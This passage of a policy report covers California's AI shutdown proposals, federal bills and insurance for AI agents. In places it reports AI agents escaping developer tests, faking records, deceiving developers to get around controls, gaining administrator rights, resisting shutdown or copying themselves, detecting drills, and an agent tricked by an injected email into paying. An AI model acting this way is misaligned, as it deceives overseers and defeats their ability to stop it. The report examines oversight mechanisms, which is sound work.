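If the bill became law, CISA would have 90 days to write the rules and would need staff who could judge an AI incident quickly. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators were seeking more money and staffing protections for the agency in November. It also describes a newer bill, introduced by Gottheimer and Lawler on 10 November, that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. Such reviews could reveal a dangerous capability before a covered incident occurs, though not necessarily before an agent escapes from a developer's own tests.

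Lieu's bill would leave state laws on AI safety in place. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The original list of barred subjects does not include shutdown orders, but a state would need incident reports to know when to issue one.

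## California's emergency shutdown proposal

California tried to require shutdown capability two years before Congress took up the idea. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In November 2026 he released nonbinding recommendations that would go further by letting state officials order a shutdown.

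### What SB 1047 counted as a full shutdown

Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. The version that the California Legislature passed required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training such a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and, where the developer controlled them, the model and all its derivatives.

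Derivatives included plain copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned versions. If someone spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing to fine-tune a model, the result became a new covered model with its own responsible developer. Suppose a company offers its model to the public, hosts a fine-tuned version for a bank, and lets a university download the weights. The company would have needed a way to shut down the public and bank versions, but not the university's copy. If the university then spent $12 million fine-tuning its copy, it might have needed a shutdown capability of its own.

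The bill left the decision to shut down to the developer, which had to specify in advance when it would do so and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. State officials could not order a shutdown, but the attorney general could sue and ask a judge for an injunction. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours among the other duties.

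The bill also placed duties on data centres that operated computing clusters, which it defined as sets of linked machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to find out who the customer was and what the work was for, and to be able to cut off the machines. The operator could then have stopped a model whose developer had lost control of it. But running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the operator would often have had no reason to check a customer running a stolen copy.

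### The open-source objection and the veto

Many programmers build on models whose weights other people publish, and some feared that the bill would let a company switch off a model they had already downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent, argued that this would make programmers reluctant to build on such models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, however, downloaded models "will not contain an immutable kill switch", because the shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled.

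That resolves the concern about shutdown, but the bill also required developers to take reasonable care that their models and derivatives did not cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. A company that publishes weights cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. It might have decided that publishing was too great a legal risk, which would have left programmers with fewer large models to download even without a shutdown requirement.

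Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach to protecting the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. He mainly objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss a small, specialised model that was just as dangerous. The ShutdownMod tests partly support this objection, since one of the models worst at obeying stop requests, Qwen 3.8 27B, can run on a gaming graphics card. However, the law Newsom signed a year later also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

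After the veto, he asked a group of experts co-led by Li for an alternative. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* notes that their June 2025 report kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch.

### SB 53 asks for disclosure

Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, became law in September 2025. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must describe how they would respond to an emergency, but they do not have to be able to shut anything down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law does not require a company to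 reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls the reporting threshold high because it generally requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked some records, but lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that showed such a risk.

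SB 53 is more useful for models that are never released to the public. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The summaries cover models like the one behind most of July's attack, but a quarterly summary would be of little help in an attack that lasted less than three days.

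### The September order and the November report

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom asked for advice on several of the ideas he had vetoed. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to assess a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it worked. The agency also had to consider placing outside verifiers inside the laboratories and extending incident reports to cover loss of control.

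The agency wrote the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The report is dated the day of the deadline. Newsom presented it in Washington two days later and called it "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | November 2026 report |
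|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Required, and companies must demonstrate it |
| State officials can order a shutdown | No | No | Yes, in an emergency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None | Ongoing, by licensed organisations |
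| Status | Vetoed | In force | Recommendations |

According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare containment protocols, which are plans for limiting the damage when a model misbehaves. The plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. The developer would have to contain a problem as soon as it found one. The state would step in only when the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act.

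### Order first, judge afterwards

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed power in the most detail. Officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, whereas the federal Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have occurred. The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. Cal OES would investigate each order afterward, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

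The legislature would have to define the standard of evidence carefully. "Compelling" evidence might take days to assemble, while a single engineer's warning could be "credible." In June, Anthropic and the federal government disagreed about how dangerous the Fable 5 jailbreak was even after both had looked at it.

In a submission to California on 15 October, Anthropic proposed letting the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic damage. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) describes this proposal and a rival one from OpenAI.

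California judges can issue temporary restraining orders within about a day, so going to court need not be slow. The independent assessment would probably take longer, and the attack on Hugging Face was over in 58 hours. The report's approach lets the state act sooner, but customers lose the service while a judge decides whether officials were right. A law could combine the two approaches by making a shutdown order lapse after, say, three days unless a judge extended it.

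The definition of an incident matters more than shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Even with a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face attack until 22 July, nine days after it ended. If the reporting duty had covered the security alert of 27 June, the state would have heard by 29 June, twelve days before the first leak.

Under the rule on least restrictive measures, officials can choose a narrower measure only if the company has built a way to carry it out. In June, Anthropic could obey only by switching off Fable 5 for everyone, and a state official bound by the rule would have faced the same problem. Anthropic now proposes "circuit breakers" that can isolate one agent, one customer, one installation or a whole model. If the law required companies to build these in advance, officials could order something less restrictive than a full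 shutdown.

An order is also more useful against a company that refuses to act than against one that can't. If a developer has lost control of its own servers, the state would need to order the cloud provider to act instead. In its submission of 20 October, OpenAI suggests assigning shutdown duties to developers, computing providers and the businesses that use models, according to what each controls. It adds that a developer cannot always disable independent copies of an open-weight model. The state's report also acknowledges that models already on outside servers are hard to stop.

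### What a drill could show

Licensed verifiers would periodically test the containment protocols, including by checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. A verifier could, for example, start harmless agents in several settings, such as the developer's servers, a partner's cloud and a fine-tuned version of the model, and then order a stop without warning. The verifier would time how long the last agent kept running. It would also check the company's list of running models against network and billing records, because a stop command cannot reach a copy that nobody has listed.

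A shutdown drill would have been useful at OpenAI. In July, its staff reported that the research model's whole family was off, but one version was still handling traffic, and the company did not shut that version down until the 29th. Some of the July agents obtained administrator rights, and a drill could also reveal whether an agent with those rights could lock out the people trying to stop it.

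A full rehearsal on a popular commercial model would cut off its customers, so verifiers would more likely halt a small share of the traffic and test the complete procedure on a separate copy. Even if a company passed twelve monthly drills in a row, and each drill was representative of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Real emergencies will also differ from the drills, and a capable model may detect that a shutdown is a drill.

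Drills begin with an order, so they don't test decisions like the one OpenAI's staff made on 27 June to let the tests continue. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst firm, says independent oversight should examine a developer's inaction as well as its actions. A verifier could do this by reading old alerts and asking why nobody stopped the activity. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends clear procedures for escalating warnings and regular exercises to practice them. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

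### Who pays the verifier

Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. If an auditor has four large clients and fails one company's shutdown mechanism, it may lose a quarter of its income, as well as access to models it needs for its research.

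CalMatters lists two remedies from the November report. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Assignment is the better protection because a verifier that finds a fault cannot lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Revocation would be difficult if only a few organisations had the necessary skills.

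Anthropic suggests that companies pay into a common fund, managed by the state, that would pay the verifiers. This would further weaken the financial tie between companies and verifiers. But the state would then choose the verifiers, pay them and hold the power to order shutdowns, so the law would also need to protect them from pressure by officials who want a particular finding. Verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, so the state could learn of a danger from someone other than the company that caused it.

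OpenAI wants auditors to check once a year that a company has followed its published rules and legal duties, and separate technical assessors to examine the safety evidence whenever serious risks appear during training, testing or internal use. A shutdown mechanism needs both kinds of review, because its switch may not work even if the company has every required document.

California has already passed laws to certify verification organisations and register AI auditors. But the September order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules for verifiers, so licensed checks of a shutdown mechanism are unlikely before the second half of that year.

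### How far a state's order reaches

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to a hearing before the government shuts down its business, but courts make exceptions for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that required inspectors to stop a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. California's proposal is similar enough that it would probably survive a due process challenge, provided that the review is quick and the law clearly defines an emergency. The second condition will be harder to meet because a dangerous AI model is harder to recognise than a dangerous slope.

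Computers in other states raise a different problem, because the Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business that takes place wholly elsewhere. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. California could similarly require companies to have a tested shutdown mechanism before offering a model to its residents.

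Ordering a worldwide halt is more ambitious. The state's best argument is that the order would apply to a company rather than a server. Courts can direct people within their jurisdiction to do things elsewhere, and according to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California. If a company in San Francisco can stop a model in a Texas data centre from its own offices, an order to do so has a reasonable chance of being upheld. A developer in another state could argue more strongly that it should only have to cut off Californians, which would leave the model running for everyone else. California would have almost no practical power over a developer or server in China.

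A California shutdown order could not switch off the Pentagon's own installation of Claude, because states cannot regulate the federal government's operations. Federal law also overrides conflicting state law, so if Congress required a developer to keep a model running for national cyber defence, that requirement would override a California order to stop it.

The federal government may go further and displace state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from President Trump's spending bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although a presidential order cannot by itself cancel a state law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes replacing the "state patchwork of laws" as a stated government goal. The limits on state law in the original FRONTIER Act would probably block the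 November report's proposals on outside verification and incident reports.

### Support, and no bill yet

Industry's position has changed considerably since 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now supports requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them. Anthropic's global affairs chief, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's 2025 expert group, said the company was encouraged by the November report's treatment of independent evaluation. Neither company's submission proposed letting officials order a shutdown before going to court, which is the part of the report most likely to meet resistance.

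The report recommends a lower reporting threshold, as safety advocates had asked. But it deals only with catastrophic risk, and CalMatters' list of its recommendations includes no insurance requirement or compensation for victims. In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' attacks, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public".

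Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, says he will work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Voters have elected Wiener to Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation, so he will not be in the legislature to write the state bill.

As of early December 2026, the proposal is not yet a bill, because legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on 7 December. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, but two-thirds of each chamber could vote to make it effective immediately.

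## How insurers word and price cover for AI agents

Neither California's proposals nor the bills in Congress would compensate a business whose AI agent makes an expensive mistake. Suppose the wholesaler's agent misreads the rule on duplicate payments and overnight sends 400 customers refunds of $1,000 each, which the firm can't recover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other leading developers offer comparable terms. Under such a cap, if the wholesaler had paid $30,000 for the model that year, it would bear at least $370,000 of the $400,000 loss unless an insurer covered it.

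### A loss without a break-in

A typical business has several insurance policies, and this loss fits none of them well. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). Here nobody broke in, and the agent used a bank password that the wholesaler had given it. Crime insurance covers theft, but nobody stole anything. General liability insurance covers injury to other people or damage to their property, but the wholesaler lost its own money. Professional liability insurance covers clients' claims over bad work, but customers who received $1,000 by mistake are unlikely to sue.

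A policy that covers mistakes by staff may not cover mistakes by an AI agent. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their policies define "user". CSIS warns that if the term means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover an agent's actions.

Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The insurance broker Aon gives a similar figure for AI risks in general, but three Aon employees helped write that report, so the two figures may not be independent. Silent cover can benefit a customer, since a broadly worded policy with no AI exclusion may well pay. But neither side knows whether it will pay until after a loss, and the insurer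 has charged nothing for the risk.

The security measures that cyber insurers usually require would not have prevented the refunds. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risk, found no standard cyber control that would have helped in 329 of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. She classified the incidents herself and has a product to sell, but the finding is plausible because a second login code, for example, can confirm who is using an account but doesn't check whether a refund is correct.

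### What cyber insurers are changing

Beazley, QBE and MSIG are reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language for autonomous systems, but none has settled on a new standard wording. Claims Journal reports that most insurers are clarifying how their existing terms apply to AI instead of adding exclusions.

QBE's position is the clearest. Its cyber policy still covers losses from a conventional cyber incident caused by an AI-related event. Suppose a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes customers' data. QBE would probably treat this as a conventional incident, because data leaks are a familiar kind of cyber loss, even though there was no hacker and the agent had permission to be there. The wholesaler's refunds didn't lead to any conventional cyber incident, so QBE's clarification does little to bring them within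 its cover.

Beazley says companies want AI risks included in broad cyber policies, and that it is developing new cover as new risks emerge. Its underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and on what terms, already ask structured questions about how a customer governs its AI. The head of cyber for North America at MSIG's US business expects that insurers will have to keep reviewing policy language as AI learns to find flaws and carry out attacks on its own.

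Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions. One would affect the wholesaler directly, because an insurer may classify the result as a "non-cyber event" when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. Another would exclude losses that a single model causes at many organisations at once.

### What 2,369 exclusions amount to

Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an optional generative AI exclusion for general liability policies that took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by generative AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The form defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which is broad enough to include an agent built on a language model.

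By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers file their forms state by state, so this total can count the same exclusion many times. CSIS counts just over sixty property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and sixty insurers each filing one exclusion in forty states would produce 2,400 filings. State regulators have approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions.

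An insurer may file an exclusion without adding it to any policy. The insurance group AIG, for example, adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically but has said it has no current plans to use the AI exclusion. The filings therefore show how many insurers could exclude AI at the next renewal, but reveal very little about how many customers have already lost cover.

Verisk's exclusion wouldn't affect the wholesaler's refunds, because general liability insurance didn't cover them anyway. It would matter if the agent told warehouse staff to overload a shelf and the shelf fell on a visitor. Its effect could then depend on its exact wording. Bloomberg Law notes that some exclusions apply to claims "for" a particular AI loss, while others apply to any claim "arising out of" AI output. The visitor's claim is for a broken leg, but it arguably arises out of the agent's instruction. The insurer W.R.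 Berkley proposed even broader wording, which excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the wholesaler could lose its cover just because the visitor's lawyer alleged that an AI was involved.

CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that sets 14 AI risks against eight kinds of policy. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, and some of the risks have no cover under any of the eight. The second finding is more useful, because the total exaggerates how far insurers have withdrawn. A business needs only one of its policies to cover a loss, and some policies, such as employment insurance, were never meant to cover risks like patent infringement.

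In July Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents, and in October it was still considering them. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the broker Marsh wrote to leading insurers that month, calling AI exclusions a "backward step" that would increase disputes and saying it would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh negotiates for buyers, so its objection is predictable, but its threat to move clients may have some influence on insurers.

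### Policies written for AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. These policies differ most in their trigger, the event that makes the insurer pay.

| Insurer | What triggers payment | Largest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The AI's accuracy falls below an agreed level | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | An AI failure, such as a false answer or a data leak | $50 million |
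| Armilla | Underperformance, false answers or regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Testudo | A legal claim over generative AI, made while the policy is in force | — |
| Cowbell, from January 2027 | An "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority | — |

Munich Re's policy suits a system that does one measurable job, such as a mortgage-screening tool that the company evaluated and insured. It would be a poor fit for the wholesaler, because if the agent takes 100,000 actions a year and the contract allows errors in 1% of them, the insurer owes nothing for 400 wrong refunds, which are only 0.4% of the total. Testudo's policy wouldn't pay either, because it requires a claim from someone else and the wholesaler's customers have no complaint.

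Cowbell's policy comes closest. National Law Review reports that the policy is for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, and is meant to cover both their own losses and claims against them. Insured events include an agent acting without required approval or producing inaccurate output, and the resulting costs can include misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI use. The wholesaler would still have to argue that its refunds were such an event, because the agent was authorized to issue them.

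AIUC sells insurance alongside a safety standard for agents, AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR. Trout, the lead writer of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for AIUC, which stands to gain if insurers accept that report's case for testing and certification.

These policies have exclusions of their own. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a model they list by name, and only while the customer uses it for the purpose disclosed to the insurer. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out almost any agent built on a large language model. In 2024, the insurer AXA XL added generative AI cover to one of its cyber policies, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so the added cover doesn't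 apply to a business that relies on an outside service.

Even a policy that clearly covers the refunds may leave open whether they count as one loss or 400. If the wholesaler must bear the first $10,000 of each loss, the insurer pays $390,000 when the 400 refunds of $1,000 count as one loss, and nothing when they count separately. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify when several errors count as a single loss, for example when they all come from one bad set of data.

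### From questions to a price

An underwriter considering the wholesaler would first want to know what its agent can do. By one rule of thumb, an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making significant changes. The wholesaler's agent has all three, because it reads customers' e-mails, sees the firm's accounts and sends money. Someone could therefore send it an e-mail that tricks it into paying them.

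The underwriter would then ask which actions a person has to approve. If a clerk must approve every refund above $500, it matters how often she refuses. If she approved all 3,000 requests last year, she may not have been checking them properly, or the agent may have made very few bad requests.

Insurers also need good logs of what an agent read, decided and did. Without them, an insurer can't learn from a loss or tell whether the policy covers it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory, after which it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Repeating the task may not reproduce the mistake, because agents can behave differently when given the same task twice.

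Underwriters should also ask whether the firm can stop the agent. A good answer would name the person who can revoke the bank password at 3 a.m. and say how long that took in the last drill. Trout and colleagues list topics for underwriters, including incident response plans, limits on how fast an agent can act, and evidence that the firm can return to an earlier version. All of these would help, but a firm may never have tested its response plan.

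Finally, the underwriter looks at test results and estimates how often the agent will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost. Past cases are a poor guide to cost. CSIS cites AI-related losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These cases have so little in common that their average would not help estimate losses from a wholesaler's refunds. The wholesaler's bank balance and payment limits are better evidence of the most it could lose in a night.

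The price should also depend on how much the customer uses the agent, because a firm that runs its agent every night has more chances of a loss than one that runs it once a month. In figures that AIUC compiled for 2023 to 2025, AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while use grew about 4.5-fold each year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, although the total roughly quadrupled. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

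### Tests in place of claims

Motor insurers can count driverless cars' claims per mile, but insurers have few past claims involving AI agents, so they use simulations. Testers can give an agent realistic jobs and count its mistakes, try to trick it into doing harm, or deliberately break one part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working.

Suppose testers give the wholesaler's agent 2,000 simulated nights of work, and it makes a serious mistake on four of them, or 0.2%. Over 250 working nights a year, that comes to one serious mistake every two years. If payment limits and approvals catch 96% of these before any money leaves, the chance of a loss is about 2% a year. At $400,000 a loss, the expected cost is $8,000 a year.

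Tests have two advantages over claims records. They measure the customer's own agent, which matters because two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates if one has better controls. They also measure the agent as it is now, while claims records may cover models that nobody uses any more.

But the $8,000 estimate is very uncertain. Four mistakes in 2,000 nights are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.5%, or an expected cost between roughly $2,000 and $20,000. The assumption about controls matters just as much. If they catch 92% of serious mistakes instead of 96%, the expected cost doubles to $16,000. An insurer that tests the model thoroughly but takes the customer's word about the controls could therefore still misprice the cover.

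A model update can immediately make a good test result out of date. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. AIUC's standard requires new tests every quarter, which is frequent by insurance standards but would probably have missed the week-long change. If an update raised the wholesaler's rate of serious mistakes from 0.2% to 1% and nobody noticed for three months, the expected cost for the year would double to $16,000.

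An insurer can protect itself by covering only the model version it tested. The customer then loses cover when the supplier changes the model, and may not know about the change. A fairer contract would require the supplier or customer to report updates, and would keep the cover in force while somebody repeats the tests.

Simulations are also least reliable for the rarest and largest losses. Testers who try to trick an agent can show that a certain disaster is possible, but if they fail, a more inventive attacker may still succeed. Insurers can learn little from tests of one agent about what happens when it deals with thousands of others. Trout and colleagues are encouraged by the record of nuclear insurers, who estimated accident rates remarkably well by the 1970s with very little data. But those insurers could send engineers to inspect a reactor that would look much the same a year later,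 and AI agents rarely stay the same for that long.

### One fault, 300 claims

The example so far assumes that one customer's mistakes don't make another's more likely. An insurer might have 1,000 customers like the wholesaler, each with a 2% chance a year of losing $400,000. It would expect 20 claims a year costing $8 million in total, or $8,000 per customer. It would also hold another $8 million in case there are twice as many claims as expected. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, the insurer would add $800 to each customer's premium.

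Suppose that 300 of the customers use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs each of those 300 customers $400,000 at once, or $120 million in total. The average annual loss is $1.2 million, or $1,200 per customer across all the insurer's customers. But the insurer must be able to pay the full $120 million in the year the fault happens. It already holds $8 million, so it needs another $112 million. At 10% a year, that extra capital costs $11.2 million annually, or $11,200 per customer.

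| Per customer, per year | Separate mistakes only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $8,000 | $9,200 |
| Cost of capital | $800 | $12,000 |
| Price before expenses | $8,800 | $21,200 |

Nobody knows the true chance of such a fault, but the price depends much more on how many firms it hits. If the chance were 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss would rise by another $1,200 per customer. If the fault hit 600 firms instead of 300, the insurer would need another $120 million of capital, which alone would add $12,000 per customer to the price.

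The 700 customers who use other models could reasonably object to paying for this. If a competitor offered them cover for $8,800, they would leave, and the remaining 300 would have to pay for the shared fault themselves. With fewer customers, the insurer would hold only $2.4 million for separate mistakes, so it would need another $117.6 million for the shared fault. Each of the 300 would then pay about $43,000 a year on top of the $8,800, to remove a risk that costs $4,000 a year on average. Most firms that could survive a $400,000 loss would rather keep the risk.

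This helps explain why insurers exclude failures of the underlying model, and why the exclusion isn't necessarily unfair to the customer. The exclusion does more harm when the customer is too small to survive the loss, because the people its agent has injured may then get nothing. A compromise is to cap what the insurer pays for a shared fault. With a cap of $40 million, the insurer needs $32 million of extra capital, and the shared fault adds $3,600 to the average price instead of $12,400. But each of the 300 firms would receive only a third of its loss.

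A large insurer might charge less than these figures suggest. The same capital can also back its policies on ships and earthquakes, since a model failure and a major earthquake are unlikely to happen in the same year. Spreading customers across many AI suppliers would help too, but three companies' models account for over 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. They point out that many software developers keep a second supplier's model as a backup. A backup helps if the first model goes offline, but not if it stays online and approves the wrong refunds without anyone noticing.

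An exclusion for model failures is also hard to apply. In the wholesaler's case, the insurer might blame the model, while the wholesaler might blame its own badly written rule for duplicate payments, because its policy covers that cause. An investigator could give the model the same instructions without the wholesaler's software and see whether it makes the same mistake. This test requires complete logs and a supplier that still offers the version of the model used at the time.

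### Credit for a working off switch

A tested shutdown should substantially reduce an insurer's expected losses. If the agent sends refunds at a steady rate from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m., stopping it after an hour reduces the loss from $400,000 to about $31,000. If the shutdown works only 59% of the time, as in the earlier five-step example, the average loss falls to about $182,000, and the expected annual cost falls from $8,000 to about $3,600.

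None of the insurers described here is known to give a discount specifically for shutdown drills, though discounts for other safeguards are common. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, including reliable backups, and that nuclear insurers' prices have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. They also recommend similar discounts for AI safeguards. A shutdown drill would be an obvious candidate because it costs little to run and measures how many minutes it takes for the last agent to stop, which an underwriter can compare between firms.

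Insurers most likely offer no discount because they have too few claims to show how much a fast stop saves. They may also doubt that a company that passes a drill at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday could stop its agents as well on a Saturday night. An insurer could address that doubt by choosing the time of the drill.

Insurers could instead make regular drills a condition of cover, which would put more pressure on customers. But if the wholesaler skipped a drill and its agent then harmed somebody, the insurer might refuse to pay, and the injured person would suffer for the wholesaler's lapse. A discount that customers lose when they skip a drill avoids this problem.

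Experience with cyber insurance gives mixed evidence on whether insurers would enforce such requirements. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, cited by CSIS, that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They report that the best-performing quarter of large US cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) averaging 29% below the market's, and credit this partly to security requirements and help for customers. Some of the gap must come from choosing careful customers, which benefits the insurer but doesn't make anyone safer unless the rejected firms improve to get cover.

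Insurance can also discourage people from reporting the problems that a shutdown is meant to stop. David Sacks, who belongs to a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal report of a safety issue to deny a company's directors cover for personal liability. He meant this to strengthen a voluntary industry agreement, but directors who might lose their cover because of a report would have a reason not to want one written.

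Insurers may find it easier to help customers stop an agent than to reward them for being able to stop one. Cyber policies often come with a 24-hour phone line and a team of specialists, and Trout and colleagues want the same for AI, with engineers who can isolate an agent or return it to a safe state. The team would need to know the customer's systems beforehand, or it could spend the first few hours finding out which password to revoke.

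### Pricing one job, or one action

Researchers have recently tried to price agents' work in units smaller than a year. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that nobody clearly assigns, prices or transfers the losses agents cause. They propose measuring risk for each combination of customer, task and recorded sequence of actions. A record of an agent checking an invoice twice before paying would then count differently from a record of it paying at once.

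They also suggest automating only when the expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk combined. If an agent saves a firm in the example $20,000 a year and its controls cost $5,000, full cover at $21,200 makes it a bad investment. With a policy that excludes the shared fault, the firm pays $8,800 and keeps a risk worth $4,000 on average if it is one of the 300. Including controls, the total is $17,800, so the agent is barely worth having, provided the firm could survive the fault.

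*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes a decentralised insurance scheme for agents that trade with strangers' agents over open networks. Many current systems for this trade treat an agent's identity as easy to create, so an owner could replace an agent that had cheated or failed with a new one under another name. A stranger would have more reason to deal with an unknown agent if an insurer had agreed to pay for its failures.

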